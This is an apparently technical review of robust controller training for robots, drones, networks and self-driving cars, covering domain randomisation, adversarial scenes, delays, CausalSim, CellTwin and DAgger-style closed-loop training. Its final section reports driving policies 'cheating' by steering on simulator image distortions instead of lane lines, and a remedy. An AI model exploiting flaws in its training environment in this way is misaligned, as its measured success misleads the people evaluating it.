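Fujinami and colleagues analyse the general case of a linear system with a quadratic cost, whose parameters the engineer estimates from N experiments. Certainty equivalence uses the estimate as if it were exact. Robust control minimises the worst-case cost over a confidence region around the estimate, and domain randomisation minimises the average cost over a distribution, which here is uniform on the same region. They measure each method's excess cost, which is its cost minus that of the best controller for the true system.

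With enough data, the excess cost of domain randomisation is at most a constant times tr(HF⁻¹)/N, where F measures how much information an experiment gives about each parameter and H measures how sharply the cost rises when the estimate is wrong. Certainty equivalence achieves the same rate, and no method can improve on that rate by more than a constant factor.

The result depends on the range of the draws shrinking as data accumulate. The bound for a general distribution has an additional term, 2 tr(VH), where V is the variance of the draws. If the designer fixes the range in advance, this term remains no matter how many experiments follow.

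Robust control has a weaker bound on excess cost, also proportional to 1/N but with a constant that is at least as large. For many systems, however, its guarantee applies after fewer experiments. In simulations of a system with three state variables, repeated with 500 random seeds, robust control and domain randomisation both stabilised the system with less data than certainty equivalence. Domain randomisation then improved faster than robust control. The early advantage of domain randomisation over certainty equivalence has not yet been proven, and its existing guarantee requires more data than the one for certainty equivalence.

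The theory also assumes that the real system belongs to the family of systems the simulator samples from. Roboticists often use domain randomisation because they know their simulator is wrong in ways that no setting of its parameters would fix, and the theorem does not cover that case.

Experiments suggest that training on simulated disturbances often helps. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) trained robot policies on simulated data and tested them in the real world. Policies trained without variation did poorly. Varying the camera position and table height helped most, lighting and background helped a little, and varying everything together worked best.

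### Traffic that tries to cause a crash

Randomly drawn disturbances rarely include the worst case, so some designers use an adversary to search for it. The adversary chooses disturbances that minimise the expected return the policy is trained to maximise. In driving, the adversary usually takes a recorded scene and changes a nearby car's path to endanger the car the policy controls.

An adversary that only maximises collisions will sometimes create an unavoidable crash. Every action then earns about the same large penalty, so the policy cannot learn which action was better. In *From Attacks to Curricula*, Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) argue that such scenes make policies overly cautious. They tested the generated scenes with a rule-based expert driver that knows the other cars' future movements, then trained the adversary to prefer scenes in which the expert could avoid a crash. Unsolvable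 scenes fell from 606 to 20, or from about 4% to 0.1% of the total. The remaining scenes were still dangerous, with an average minimum time to collision of about 0.58 seconds, almost the same as before.

A second network predicted the current policy's chance of success in each scene, and training used scenes with a low predicted chance more often. The policies were trained on 382 scenes from Waymo's recordings and tested on 98 others.

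| Training | Crashes, ordinary scenes | Crashes, adversarial scenes | Route completed, ordinary scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 18.65% | 40.31% | 73.69% |
| Unrestricted adversary | 15.95% | 35.77% | 75.73% |
| Adversary with solvable scenes | 14.79% | 33.27% | 77.84% |
| Solvable scenes, chosen by difficulty | 11.80% | 31.37% | 79.30% |

The policy trained with the complete method crashed about a third less often in ordinary scenes than the one trained on recorded traffic. It also completed more of the route, so it did not become safer by driving less. Using solvable scenes alone lowered the crash rate by 1.2 percentage points, but results varied by one to three points between training runs, so that benefit is less certain. Training with the unrestricted adversary also improved route completion, so unsolvable scenes did less harm here than one would expect from the argument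 about caution. All four policies crashed far too often for use on a road.

### Balancing and walking under pushes

Truong, Nguyen and Doan (2026), in *Learning and Control in Physically Coupled Dynamical Systems*, mounted a pendulum on a tilting board. One learned controller uses a motor to swing a horizontal arm and keep a pole upright at the arm's end, while another tilts the board to steer a marble through a maze. They trained the pendulum's controller only in simulation, with random tilting at up to 60° per second. In later stages of training, they also varied motor strength, friction, inertia, sensor noise and delay around values measured on the hardware.

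On the real device, they recorded the pole for 162 seconds with the board still and 338 seconds with it moving.

| Pole angle within | Board still | Board moving |
|---|---|---|
| ±2° | 61.5% of the time | 47.5% |
| ±4° | 91.3% | 79.5% |
| ±6° | 98.5% | 93.7% |
| ±10° | about 99.5% | about 99.5% |

The motion reduced precision, but the pole stayed upright almost the whole time. Part of the lost precision may come from the measurement, because the policy steers the pole toward true vertical while the sensor measures its angle relative to the board, which tilted by up to 7.7°.

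The real board never turned faster than 33° per second, about half the maximum in training, a margin Truong and colleagues chose deliberately. In simulation, success fell to 71.8% at the hardest setting with twice the real delay. The test had only one recording per condition and no comparison policy trained without disturbances, so it shows that this training was enough but not how much of it was needed.

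Banuş, Saranlı and Ankaralı (2026) ran a more systematic test on a simulated four-legged robot in *Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control*. They trained a policy that adjusts the footholds, forces and rhythm of a conventional walking controller. Each push was a sudden change in the robot's velocity, and the maximum change rose from 1 to 3 metres per second during training. They then tested three trained policies on pushes in six directions and ten sizes, from 0.5 to 5 metres per second, with 100 trials per combination for each policy. They counted the robot as surviving if it stayed up for 5.5 seconds after the push.

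The controller trained on simulated pushes survived 77.3% of trials on average, against 50.4% for a conventional controller and 54.0% for a reinforcement learning policy that commands the joints directly. It survived every trial with a push of up to 2 metres per second. The protection also extended beyond the training range, with survival for pushes to the left falling to 50% only at 4.19 metres per second. But Banuş and colleagues caution that the other learned policy followed a published recipe and had not been trained specifically for this test. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of the pushes from that of the controller's design.

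This experiment also shows a practical reason to use simulation. Each policy trained for 85 million steps at 100 steps per second, or nearly ten days of continuous walking, with a push every two seconds on average. No laboratory would give a real robot that many pushes, roughly 400,000, many of them strong enough to knock over an untrained robot. The simulator ran 256 robots in parallel, and falls damaged no hardware. Similarly, the driving adversary can produce near-collisions on demand, which a test fleet cannot do safely.

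### The price of a wide range

Training on too wide a range of simulated disturbances can make a controller steer harder than the actual plant requires, or leave no rule that works across the whole range. Suppose the designer is unsure of the example plant's growth factor, which is 1.2, and trains on factors up to 2.1. A rule u = −kx keeps a plant with factor g stable only if g − k lies between −1 and 1, so k must be above 1.1. The controller would then steer the actual plant over 50% harder than the expert, whose k is 0.7. If the factors range from 0 to 2.2, k would have to be both above 1.2 and below 1, so no rule of this kind can stabilize the plant for every factor.

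Robot policies trained on a wide range of simulated conditions usually become cautious. A policy that must succeed on slippery and rough floors, with weak and strong motors, may learn movements that are safe in all these conditions but slow or imprecise on the real robot. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends measuring the robot's important properties first, then randomising only around what remains uncertain. *Physical AI* instead describes starting with a narrow range and widening it automatically whenever the policy performs well enough. This makes learning easier, but the designer must still decide how wide the range should become. Even a range that contains the true value can help little if training rarely samples values near it.

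Training with the wrong range can make a controller substantially less accurate. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compared three ranges for a walking humanoid and measured how far its forward speed differed from the commanded speed. The typical error was 0.20 metres per second with a tuned range, 0.27 with a wide one and 0.35 with a narrow one, so in this test a range that was too wide did less harm than one that was too narrow.

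## What is lost when a disturbance is simulated or summarised?

The range of a simulated disturbance determines only how large it can be. A real disturbance may also last for many steps, occasionally be extreme, or depend on what the controller has just done. Its effects reach the controller through sensors and other components that add delays. Independent random draws have none of these properties, and widening their range does not add them.

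### A measurement that arrives one step late

A delay in the example plant shows why. Add a random push w(k) at each step, independent of all the others, with mean zero and variance σ²:

x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k) + w(k)

Under the rule u = −Kx, the variance of x settles at σ²/(1 − (1.2 − K)²). This is smallest at K = 1.2 whatever σ is, so training with more noise still gives a gain of 1.2. Varying the plant's growth factor evenly over a modest range centred on 1.2 also gives a gain of 1.2.

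Suppose that in deployment the measurement arrives one step late. The controller then applies u(k) = −Kx(k−1), and without further pushes x follows

x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) − Kx(k−1)

How fast x grows or shrinks depends on the roots of z² − 1.2z + K = 0. With K = 1.2, the roots are a complex pair of magnitude √1.2, so x swings from side to side and the swings grow by about 9.5% per step. With K = 0.36, both roots are 0.6, so x shrinks, and the ratio of each value to the previous one tends to 0.6. No other gain makes errors decay faster under this delay. The table follows x after a single push to 0.1.

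| Step | Gain 1.2, no delay | Gain 1.2, delay | Gain 0.36, delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.000 | 0.120 | 0.120 |
| 4 | 0.000 | −0.167 | 0.065 |
| 7 | 0.000 | 0.226 | 0.022 |
| 10 | 0.000 | −0.296 | 0.007 |
| 13 | 0.000 | 0.378 | 0.002 |

A simulator without the delay would also rank controllers in the wrong order. Under independent noise, a gain of 1.2 looks better than the expert's gain of 0.7, which gives x a variance a third higher. With the delay, the plant is stable only for gains between 0.2 and 1, so the expert's gain still works but a gain of 1.2 makes the plant unstable.

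Mandralis, Murray and Gharib (2025), in *Quadrotor Morpho-Transition*, trained a controller in simulation for a 5.5-kilogram robot that flies like a drone, tilts its rotors in mid-air and lands on its wheels. The training included random pushes and varied thrust and motor response, but the controller worked on the real robot only if training also included a 20-millisecond delay in the observations and the time the motors take to respond.

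Even then, the robot rolled from side to side more than it did under a conventional model-based controller. Mandralis and colleagues attribute this to errors in their estimates of the delay and motor response. The conventional controller worked even though its model included neither, so a delay does not harm every controller equally. The comparison is loose because they describe only one representative landing for each controller.

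Large neural networks add their own delay because they take time to compute an action. *Learning to Act While Waiting* (Zhu, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) puts this delay at about 100 milliseconds for one common robot policy and over 300 for some others. In simulated tests reported in *Homeward* (2026), success rates fell by 15 to 48 percentage points when robot policies acted on observations a quarter of a second old, because the policies repeated movements the robot had already made.

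A controller can compensate for a delay if it has the right inputs. In the example plant, a controller that remembers its last action can calculate the current state as 1.2x(k−1) + u(k−1), apply the gain of 1.2, and bring x back to zero within two steps. Zhu and colleagues did something similar when they fine-tuned policies on real robot arms. Besides the delayed observation, their learner received the actions already under way and a newer observation from partway through the computation. On three tasks, including plugging in a power connector, success rose from about 40% to nearly 100% within 100 to 125 attempts. Versions that paused to compute, or that lacked the extra inputs, struggled to reach 80% on two of the tasks within the same number of attempts.

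### Gusts that last and gusts that are rare

Independent noise also lacks persistence. Suppose each push on the example plant is 0.9 times the previous one plus a small new random part, like a wind that changes slowly. The rule u = −1.2x leaves x equal to the latest push. A controller that remembers its last state and action can work out the last push, subtract 0.9 times that push from its next action, and cut the variance of x by 81%. A controller trained under independent noise of the same variance would not learn to do this, because the last push would not help predict the next.

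For the general case, Leon and Kara (2026), in *Discrete-Time Stochastic Control Beyond i.i.d. Noise*, bound how much a controller loses by using only the last N states and actions to estimate the current noise. The error in that estimate falls roughly as √N ρ^√N, where ρ is below 1 and gets smaller the faster the noise's dependence on its past fades. The guarantee holds only if that dependence is fairly weak, so it does not cover a wind as persistent as the one above.

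A variance also doesn't determine how often extreme events occur. The first learner trained for the example plant lost control once x passed 0.35. If pushes are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.07, one larger than 0.35 comes about once in 1.7 million steps. If 99% of steps have no push and the other 1% have a push of 0.7 in either direction, the variance is the same, but a push large enough to cause loss of control comes about once in 100 steps.

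Real wind has both persistent and extreme gusts. In *Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control*, Huang (2026) tested how much this matters for learned drone controllers by training them in five simulated conditions: no wind, isolated smooth gusts, Gaussian turbulence, turbulence with added vortices and gust fronts, and a detailed fluid simulation of air near the ground. The winds had similar average speeds and turbulence strength, so they differed mainly in structure. Huang tested every controller in every condition, at wind speeds up to 12 metres per second.

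The choice of training wind made little difference. The controller trained on isolated gusts, which took the least computation to simulate of the four winds, performed best in every test condition, including the fluid simulation. The ranking was the same for a 27-gram drone that is more sensitive to wind. Robustness was limited by how much force the rotors could produce rather than by the realism of the wind. The drones were simulated and only had to hover, but the result is good evidence that a more realistic disturbance doesn't always produce a safer controller.

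### Learning to discount a noisy reading

Training with noise can also give a policy protection that appears when the policy is tested on recordings but shrinks once it controls the arm. In *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, Malili (2026) trained diffusion policies and a simpler feedforward network on two simulated robot-arm tasks, assembling a nut and moving a can, with 200 human demonstrations of each. Malili added independent Gaussian noise to the object's recorded position and left the demonstrated actions unchanged. Malili wrote down the predictions and criteria for each test before collecting its data.

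Training with noise makes a policy respond less to the position reading. To measure this, Malili shifted the reading by 5 millimetres in recorded states and compared the change in the policy's action with the change for a policy trained without noise. The ratio of the two changes is α.

The policy can respond less because it has another source of information. The people who gave the demonstrations moved the robot's hand towards the object, so the hand's position is itself a clue to where the object is. If V is the variance of the error in that clue and s² is the variance of the noise, the best way to combine the two gives the reading a weight of

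α = V/(V + s²)

For diffusion policies on the nut task, √V was about 6.5 millimetres. With 12 millimetres of noise, α is 42.25/(42.25 + 144), or about 0.23, so an error of 10 millimetres in the reading would shift the policy's estimate of the object's position by only 2.3 millimetres.

This value of V comes from the measured response at 12 millimetres, so only the other noise levels test the formula. At those levels, it predicted ten measured ratios with an average error of 0.025. An earlier prediction, which took V from a statistical model of the demonstrations, had failed. That model put √V at about 30 millimetres and α at 0.86.

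In the demonstrations, a person who could see the object moved the hand, so the hand's position gave a clue to the object's location that was independent of the reading. In deployment, the policy moves the hand. If the reading is off by 10 millimetres for a whole run, perhaps because of a misaligned camera, the hand heads for the wrong place, and its position then agrees with the wrong reading instead of providing an independent clue.

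Malili tested this with a constant 10-millimetre offset and measured how far the robot's aim moved. Fifteen noise-trained policies performed well enough, and had an α far enough below 1, to be included in the comparison. In all fifteen, the aim moved further than α would suggest, though in one the difference was within the margin of error. Malili had predicted that all fifteen would follow the offset fully. By a criterion set in advance, eight did and seven followed it partly.

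When the object itself moved, the three simpler networks among the seven policies followed it only 60% to 81% of the way, so they were sluggish rather than protected against bad readings. Malili did not run this check on the four diffusion policies, which may have kept some protection.

Noise in training also made the diffusion policies less successful. On the can task with perfect readings, the policies trained without noise always succeeded, while those trained with 6, 12 and 24 millimetres of noise succeeded in 88%, 65% and 22% of runs. Even with 12 millimetres of independent noise in the readings, no diffusion configuration trained with noise beat the policies trained without it on average, in either task. A plausible reason is that diffusion policies carry out several actions per reading, which already averages out fast noise. Training with noise did help the simpler networks on the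 nut task, by 17 to 30 percentage points.

Malili used α to predict the success rate of new diffusion policies on the can task to within 3 percentage points. But the amount of noise in training predicted the success rate equally well, so it is unclear whether the discounting caused the failures. All the experiments ran in simulation, with two random seeds per configuration, and the policies received object positions instead of camera images. Real perception errors vary with viewpoint and what blocks the view, and nobody has tested the formula on them.

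### Recordings that depend on the old controller

Replaying a recorded disturbance preserves its persistence and any extremes it contains, but assumes that the recording would have been the same if the controller had acted differently. *CausalSim* (Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues, 2022) calls this the exogenous-trace assumption. It holds for the weather, which a car's steering does not affect, but often fails when other parts of the system respond to the controller.

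The main example is video streaming. A player downloads a video in short chunks, and a controller chooses the quality of each chunk, which determines its size. Simulators commonly replay recorded download speeds. But a connection takes time to get up to speed, so a small chunk downloads at a lower average speed than a large one.

Suppose a connection loses 0.3 seconds at the start of each download and then runs at 10 megabits per second. A 2-megabit chunk takes 0.5 seconds, an average of 4 megabits per second. A 20-megabit chunk takes 2.3 seconds, an average of 8.7 megabits per second. If the recording comes from a controller that chose small chunks, a simulator that replays the recorded 4 megabits per second will predict 5 seconds for the large chunk. If each chunk holds four seconds of video, the simulated player would gradually run out of video, while a real player would build up a reserve.

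CausalSim treats the recorded speed m as the result of the controller's action a and hidden network conditions u, so that m = F(a, u). It estimates u from the recording, then calculates the speed another action would have produced under the same conditions. Because each moment in a recording shows the result of only one action, Alomar and colleagues use data from a randomised trial. Each streaming session in the trial gets one of several controllers at random, so the hidden conditions have the same distribution for every controller.

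In the simplest case, speed is a factor for the action multiplied by a number for the conditions. Suppose one group always downloads large chunks, at an average speed of 8, and another always downloads small ones, at an average speed of 4. Conditions are the same on average for both groups, so the factor for large chunks must be twice the factor for small ones. A small chunk that downloaded at a speed of 3 would have downloaded at 6 if it had been large.

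Real data are messier, so CausalSim uses three neural networks. One estimates u, and another uses that estimate to predict what happens next in the player. The third learns to identify, from the estimate of u alone, which controller made the recording. Training adjusts the first network so that the second predicts accurately but the third cannot identify the controller, because a correct estimate of the conditions should contain no information about the controller.

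Alomar and colleagues tested CausalSim on more than 230,000 streaming sessions. They left out one controller's data and predicted the share of time its videos would spend stalled. CausalSim's errors ranged from 2% to 28%, against 49% to 68% for plain replay. A neural network trained on the same recordings without CausalSim's correction had errors of 29% to 187%, so a more flexible model is not enough by itself. Replay also predicted that a retuned controller would stall more than a rival, but it stalled less in live use. All three methods predicted the player's reserve of video well when the new controller made similar choices to the recorded one.

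The correction works only if the controller's actions do not change the hidden conditions. It would fail for a controller that chooses the route data takes through a network, because changing the route changes those conditions.

### A network that reacts within milliseconds

A 5G base station divides its capacity among phones every half millisecond, based partly on how much data is waiting for each. *Neural Emulation*, by Jamieson, Wan and Xie, describes the resulting cycle. What an application sends affects its queue at the base station, which affects how much capacity it gets and therefore the delay it measures. That delay affects what the application sends next. Replaying recorded capacity breaks this cycle, because the capacity was a response to a different program's queue.

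*CellTwin* (Wan, Xie and Jamieson, 2026) compared live networks with emulators, which are programs that imitate a network so that real applications can run over it. Standard recording tools measure capacity by sending as much data as the network will take. In one test, such a tool competed with a large continuous download and got about half the capacity. When the recording was replayed, a video player received that same half and settled on 4K quality. On the live network, the player paused between chunks, so it had little data waiting, and the base station gave most of the capacity to the download. The player therefore chose a much lower quality, which kept the amount of waiting data small. In another test, a program that limits its own sending rate ran about four times as fast in replay as on the live network.

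Simulators that model the whole network preserve the cycle, but they usually divide capacity by simple textbook rules. The one Wan and colleagues tried gave much lower speeds than the real network.

CellTwin instead learns how a commercial base station behaves. Its main model predicts the phones' next capacity shares from the recent queues, signal quality and capacity shares of all the phones in the cell, so its predictions change with what the tested application sends. Wan and colleagues could not observe the queues of other people's phones, so a second model reconstructs them from the base station's scheduling messages, which a radio receiver can pick up.

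This roughly halved the error of earlier emulators for web pages, video, calls and games, but sizeable errors remained. The error in a video call's target data rate, for example, was 23%, compared with over 55% for the replay tools. With two to four phones running different applications, average errors in speed and delay were between 10% and 27%.

### What it costs to put the structure back

More detailed simulators can restore much of what a summary loses. A known, fixed delay is easy to include, and Mandralis and colleagues added one as a single simulation step. Varying delays are harder to reproduce. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026), a survey, describes domain randomisation as a partial remedy and calls for controllers that identify the delay while they run.

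Designers can also imitate effects that the simulator's own parameters cannot produce, such as complicated friction in the joints. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* describes doing this with a small neural network that calculates extra joint torques from the robot's current state. The network gets new random weights at the start of each episode and keeps them until the end, so within an episode the same state always produces the same disturbance. The method needs no recordings from the real robot, and policies trained with it walked on a real 100-kilogram humanoid. Delays still have to be added separately.

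Simulating the reactions of other components takes more work because someone has to measure them. Wan and colleagues recorded 237 two-minute sessions over three months, using up to four phones, synchronised clocks and a radio receiver. They then trained four models, each for a week on its own high-end graphics processor. The models cover only data sent to the phones, and would need retraining for another operator or if the base station changed how it shares capacity. CausalSim takes less than ten minutes to train, but it needs a randomised trial first, so its users must already have several controllers running on a live system.

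## How is a controller trained on the situations it creates itself?

A controller can be run and then trained on the states it reaches, but a person or an algorithm has to supply the right action for those states. This is more direct than training with noise, shifted images or random pushes, which take the controller to states that a designer chose. The controller's own mistakes may take it to different states.

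### The DAgger algorithm

Ross and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm called Dataset Aggregation, or DAgger. It needs an expert, a person or a program, that can give the right action in any state.

1. Record the expert doing the task and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Run the current policy and store the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the action it would take in each of those states.
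4. Add these states and actions to all the earlier data.
5. Train a new policy on the whole collection and return to step 2.

After a set number of rounds, the designer keeps the policy that does best in validation. The expert can also take some of the actions in step 2, but less often each round, because early policies make mistakes that later ones will not.

In the one-dimensional example, suppose a gust pushes x to 0.4 while the first learner is in control. Over the next 15 steps, x grows to 1.12. The expert labels these states with u = −0.7x, from −0.28 at the start to −0.784 at the end. If the retrained policy interpolates linearly between 0.1 and 0.4, where it has no data, it matches the expert up to 1.12 and recovers from the same gust. Without the gust, the learner would have stayed within the range of the original recordings, and DAgger would have collected nothing new. DAgger finds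 the states that a policy reaches under the disturbances present during its runs, so those disturbances still have to be realistic.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. In each round, a person supplied the correct steering for about 1,000 images from one lap. The DAgger policy stopped falling off after 15 rounds. A policy cloned from the person's own laps did not improve with more laps, since those laps were all much alike. In *Super Mario Bros.*, a cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the recordings had no examples of getting past one from close up. Policies trained on their own runs also got stuck at first, but they then learned how to get free from the expert's labels.

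### Why the extra cost grows with T

A cloned policy's total cost can exceed the expert's by up to T²ε, where ε is the policy's error rate on the states the expert visits. For DAgger, ε is instead the error rate on the states the learner reaches. As before, u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

Imagine a run in which the learner acts for the first t steps and the expert acts for the rest. With t = 0 this is the expert's own run, and with t = T it is the learner's. Raising t by one gives the learner one more action, in a state that the learner has reached by itself. If it picks the expert's action, the cost stays the same, and otherwise the cost rises by at most u. Adding up these increases over all T steps gives

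extra cost ≤ uTε

For T = 100, ε = 0.001 and u = 5, the extra cost is at most 0.5, compared with 10 for cloning.

Ross and colleagues must still show that DAgger finds a policy with a small error on its own states, even though every retraining changes those states. They use a result from online learning, the study of predictors that receive new data in every round. If each new policy is the best one on all the data so far, the average loss of the policies, each measured on its own states, approaches ε_N. This is the loss that the best single policy would have had over all N rounds. At least one policy in the sequence must therefore do about that well on its own states. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, that policy's extra cost is at most uTε_N plus a term that does not grow with T.

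This version of the theorem assumes unlimited runs in each round. With only a few runs per round, the number of rounds in the guarantee grows with T², so for a lap of 1,000 steps it is roughly a million. The kart needed 15, so the guarantee greatly overestimates the number needed here. The proof also requires a strongly convex loss, which is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. The kart's linear controller met this requirement, but deep networks generally do not.

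### When the expert has no good answer

The bound helps only if the expert gives good labels in every state the learner reaches, some policy of the chosen type can reproduce those labels, and the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes with only a limited loss in performance. Each of these conditions can fail in driving.

In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) tested whether an expert's labels would have prevented a student's crashes. The student, meaning the policy that learns from the expert, was a camera-based driving model. The expert was PDM-Lite, a rule-based program that receives the exact positions of all vehicles from the simulator. They calculated what would have happened if the car had followed the expert's plan from each state before a collision. In roughly 30% of these states, the car would still have crashed.

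One reason was that PDM-Lite follows a fixed route and brakes fully when a collision is imminent, even if the car cannot stop in time but could steer around the obstacle. Zhong and colleagues added paths shifted to the side and, at junctions, several lower speeds. They kept only the plans that avoided a collision in a short simulation.

Timing also matters, because past a certain point no action can prevent the crash. A wrong action just before that point may ruin the rest of the run, in which case u is as large as T and the bound grows with T² again. In one of their two rounds of data collection, Zhong and colleagues therefore gave the expert control once braking alone would no longer prevent a collision but changing path still might.

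An expert may also act on information that the student lacks. If it brakes for a car outside the view of the student's camera, two identical camera images may have different labels, one for braking and one for driving on. No policy that relies only on the camera can match both, so ε_N cannot fall below a certain level, however many rounds DAgger runs. Zhong and colleagues reduced the problem by restricting the expert to the student's field of view.

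### Labels from the recorded drive

Closed-loop training for cars can use scenes reconstructed from recordings, a learned world model, or a conventional simulator with computer-game graphics. Each can be combined with different sources for the correct action.

The recording is the easiest source of training targets to obtain, but it shows only what a person did in slightly different states. If a simulated car goes straight on at a junction where the human driver turned left, steering it back towards the human's path makes no sense. *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models* (Zhang, Karkus and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by keeping the simulated vehicles close to the recording. Its method, CAT-K (Closest Among Top-K), applies to policies that choose each vehicle's next short movement from a fixed list, much as a language model chooses its next word.

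At each step, the simulator takes the K movements that the policy rates most likely and carries out the one that ends closest to the recorded position. The training label is the movement from the whole list that would bring the vehicle closest to the recording. With K = 1, the vehicle follows the policy. If K covers the whole list, the vehicle follows the recording as closely as the list allows, which amounts to ordinary cloning. Intermediate values of K produce states that the policy is likely to reach and from which the human's path is still a sensible goal.

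Earlier work on traffic models added random noise to recorded paths, with little benefit. Zhang and colleagues suspect that such noise covers too few of the states the policy would actually visit and many that it never would.

CAT-K needs a fixed list of movements, exactly known dynamics and fresh runs throughout training. Policies that drive from camera images rarely meet these requirements. *RoaD* (Garcia-Cobo, Igl and colleagues, 2025) avoids them by using the policy's own best runs as demonstrations. The policy proposes 64 paths, and the simulator carries out the one closest to the human's over the next two seconds. If even that path is more than 3 metres off on average, the software gradually blends it into the human's path. The policy then trains on the resulting runs as if an expert had driven them, so nobody has to calculate corrective actions.

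The runs took place in AlpaSim, an NVIDIA simulator that reconstructs recorded streets by Gaussian splatting. This technique represents a scene as many small, soft-edged blobs of colour, which software can draw from new viewpoints. The simulator also includes a 200-millisecond control delay and errors in the car's estimate of its own motion.

The policy needs the guidance because training on its own unselected output gives it no information about how to improve. The original policy drove 0.44 kilometres between incidents (collisions or departures from the marked lanes). Training on unguided runs raised this only to 0.48, while the full method raised it to 0.63. Choosing among the policy's 64 proposed paths without blending in the human's path gave 0.50, probably because the proposals were too similar.

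### A teacher that drives from a map

A policy that stays close to the recording gets no practice in states further away. *OPTED* (Da Col, Igl and colleagues, 2026) lets the student drive freely and takes the labels from a second learned policy, the teacher. The teacher receives only a map and the positions of nearby road users, so it can train by reinforcement learning in a simulator that doesn't render images. Its reward increases with progress along the route and decreases when it collides or leaves the road. These failures do not end a training run, so the teacher also learns to recover from them.

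In OPTED, the student drives from camera images in the AlpaSim simulator. At each state the student reaches, the software copies the positions of all vehicles into the teacher's simulator. The teacher drives from there for a few seconds, and its path becomes the label for that state. Unlike DAgger, OPTED discards old data and trains on only the 512 most recent runs.

A teacher that drives better can be harder for a student to imitate. Da Col and colleagues compared three teachers in a simpler setting where the student also received map data. The two teachers with an internal memory scored higher for their own driving, but their students covered only 56% and 66% of the teacher's distance between failures, against 90% for the student of the teacher without memory. This is probably because a decision based on memory cannot be reproduced from the current observation alone. A teacher placed in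 the student's state also lacks the memory it would have built up on the way there.

*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) combines a similar teacher with self-play, in which copies of the policy drive all the vehicles. The other cars therefore react, and difficult encounters keep arising as the policy changes, but the cars react like the policy rather than like human drivers. The simulator draws vehicles as plain boxes and lanes as strips. After self-play, the visual part of the network trains on pairs of real and simplified images so that both produce the same internal signals, while the planning part stays fixed. The policy cannot practise responding to debris, weather or lighting because the simulator leaves them out.

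### Learning from a reward

A policy trained with reinforcement learning can discover behavior beyond what an expert or a recording shows it. *CLEAR*, by Shi, Cai and colleagues (2026), uses this method to train a camera-based policy in CARLA, a conventional driving simulator. The reward is based on how much of the route the car completes. Minor faults reduce the reward, while a collision or running a red light incurs a large penalty and ends the run.

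A network trained on expert demonstrations proposes a path and a speed, and reinforcement learning adjusts only the speed and the sideways position of the path at four points ahead. The policy still needed a lot of experience to improve on the original network. Its driving score was 12.7 after 10 million simulator steps, below the original network's 18.4, and 39.9 after 100 million. Shi and colleagues also increased the amount of data per update, so the longer training may not explain the whole gain. They have not yet tested whether the policy transfers to a real car.

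Training can also combine rewards and labels. Gao and colleagues accumulated their data over several rounds, as in DAgger, but some states had no target path. For those states, training only penalised faults in the plan, such as passing within 0.3 metres of a road edge or another vehicle. According to Yang and colleagues, most such systems use a teacher to stabilise reward-driven training rather than replace it.

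### How comma.ai's simulator produces its own labels

Goff and colleagues get corrective actions from recordings without a map, a reward or a separate expert. They train a world model on up to 400,000 one-minute recordings of human driving. The model receives two seconds of past images and positions, plus one second from later in the same recording, and generates the images in between. Because it receives that later second, its videos lead to where the human driver ended up.

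The same network predicts the path from the car's present position to that future, and this path is used as the label. Suppose the policy has drifted 40 centimetres to the left, while the recording shows the car in the middle of its lane five seconds later. A path connecting the two positions has to lead back to the right. Goff and colleagues call this recovery pressure. Without the future images, the predicted path did not lead back from a bad position.

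In each training step, the policy chooses an action, and the vehicle model, with its varying steering delay and wind, converts it into a new position. The world model then generates the image seen from that position. The path predictor computes a path to the recorded future, and the vehicle model, run in reverse, converts this path into an action. The policy is trained to output that action. Many copies of the simulator run in parallel and regularly receive the latest version of the policy.

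The vehicle model is separate from the world model, which takes positions as input rather than steering commands, so engineers can change the delay or the wind without retraining the world model. The same labels also work with comma.ai's other simulator, which redraws recorded images. That simulator treats the scene as static, has to fill in whatever was hidden in the original image, and renders reflections and headlights incorrectly at night.

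The world model generates each image from its own earlier ones, so its errors can accumulate just as a controller's do. To counter this, Goff and colleagues added noise to the past images in 30% of training samples, which they found essential. When they commanded a half-metre drift to one side, the generated images showed the car moving slightly less than that. A policy trained on such images therefore learns from errors that look slightly smaller than they are.

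Policies trained in either simulator steered back to a good lane position in all 24 tests in a third simulator. A policy trained only on recordings did so in 5, although it predicted human driving slightly better on recordings left out of its training data.

### Cheating with the simulator's flaws

A policy can do well in a simulator by relying on flaws in its images. The distortions in comma.ai's redrawn images grow as the car strays from the recorded path, and they look different depending on the direction of the shift. The correct action is always to return towards the recorded path, so a policy can learn to steer by the distortions instead of by the lane lines. Goff and colleagues call this cheating. Images from a real road have no such distortions, so a policy that depends on them would fail to correct its errors there.

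Their remedy limits how much information can pass from the visual part of the network to the part that steers. The visual part trains separately to predict things such as lane lines, road edges and the car ahead. During this training, the software adds random noise to its output signals. If a signal's variance is SNR times that of the noise, it can carry at most

½ log₂(1 + SNR) bits

A signal three times as strong as the noise in this sense carries one bit, so 700 of them would carry 700 bits, which is roughly the limit Goff and colleagues chose for the whole visual output. For comparison, an uncompressed colour image of 128 by 256 pixels takes up almost 800,000 bits. The network has to use most of this small capacity for the road and the traffic, so fine distortions tend to get lost. This makes cheating harder but does not rule it out, and Goff and colleagues report no comparison with a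 policy trained without the limit.

Other designs, including those of Garcia-Cobo and colleagues and Da Col and colleagues, keep the visual part of the network fixed during closed-loop training so that it cannot adapt to the flaws. Garcia-Cobo and colleagues also tested their policy in scenes reconstructed with a different technique. Its advantage over the original policy, measured in kilometres between incidents, fell from 0.47 to 0.25. The policy may therefore have learned some behaviour that works only with one kind of image, although the results varied too much for a firm conclusion.

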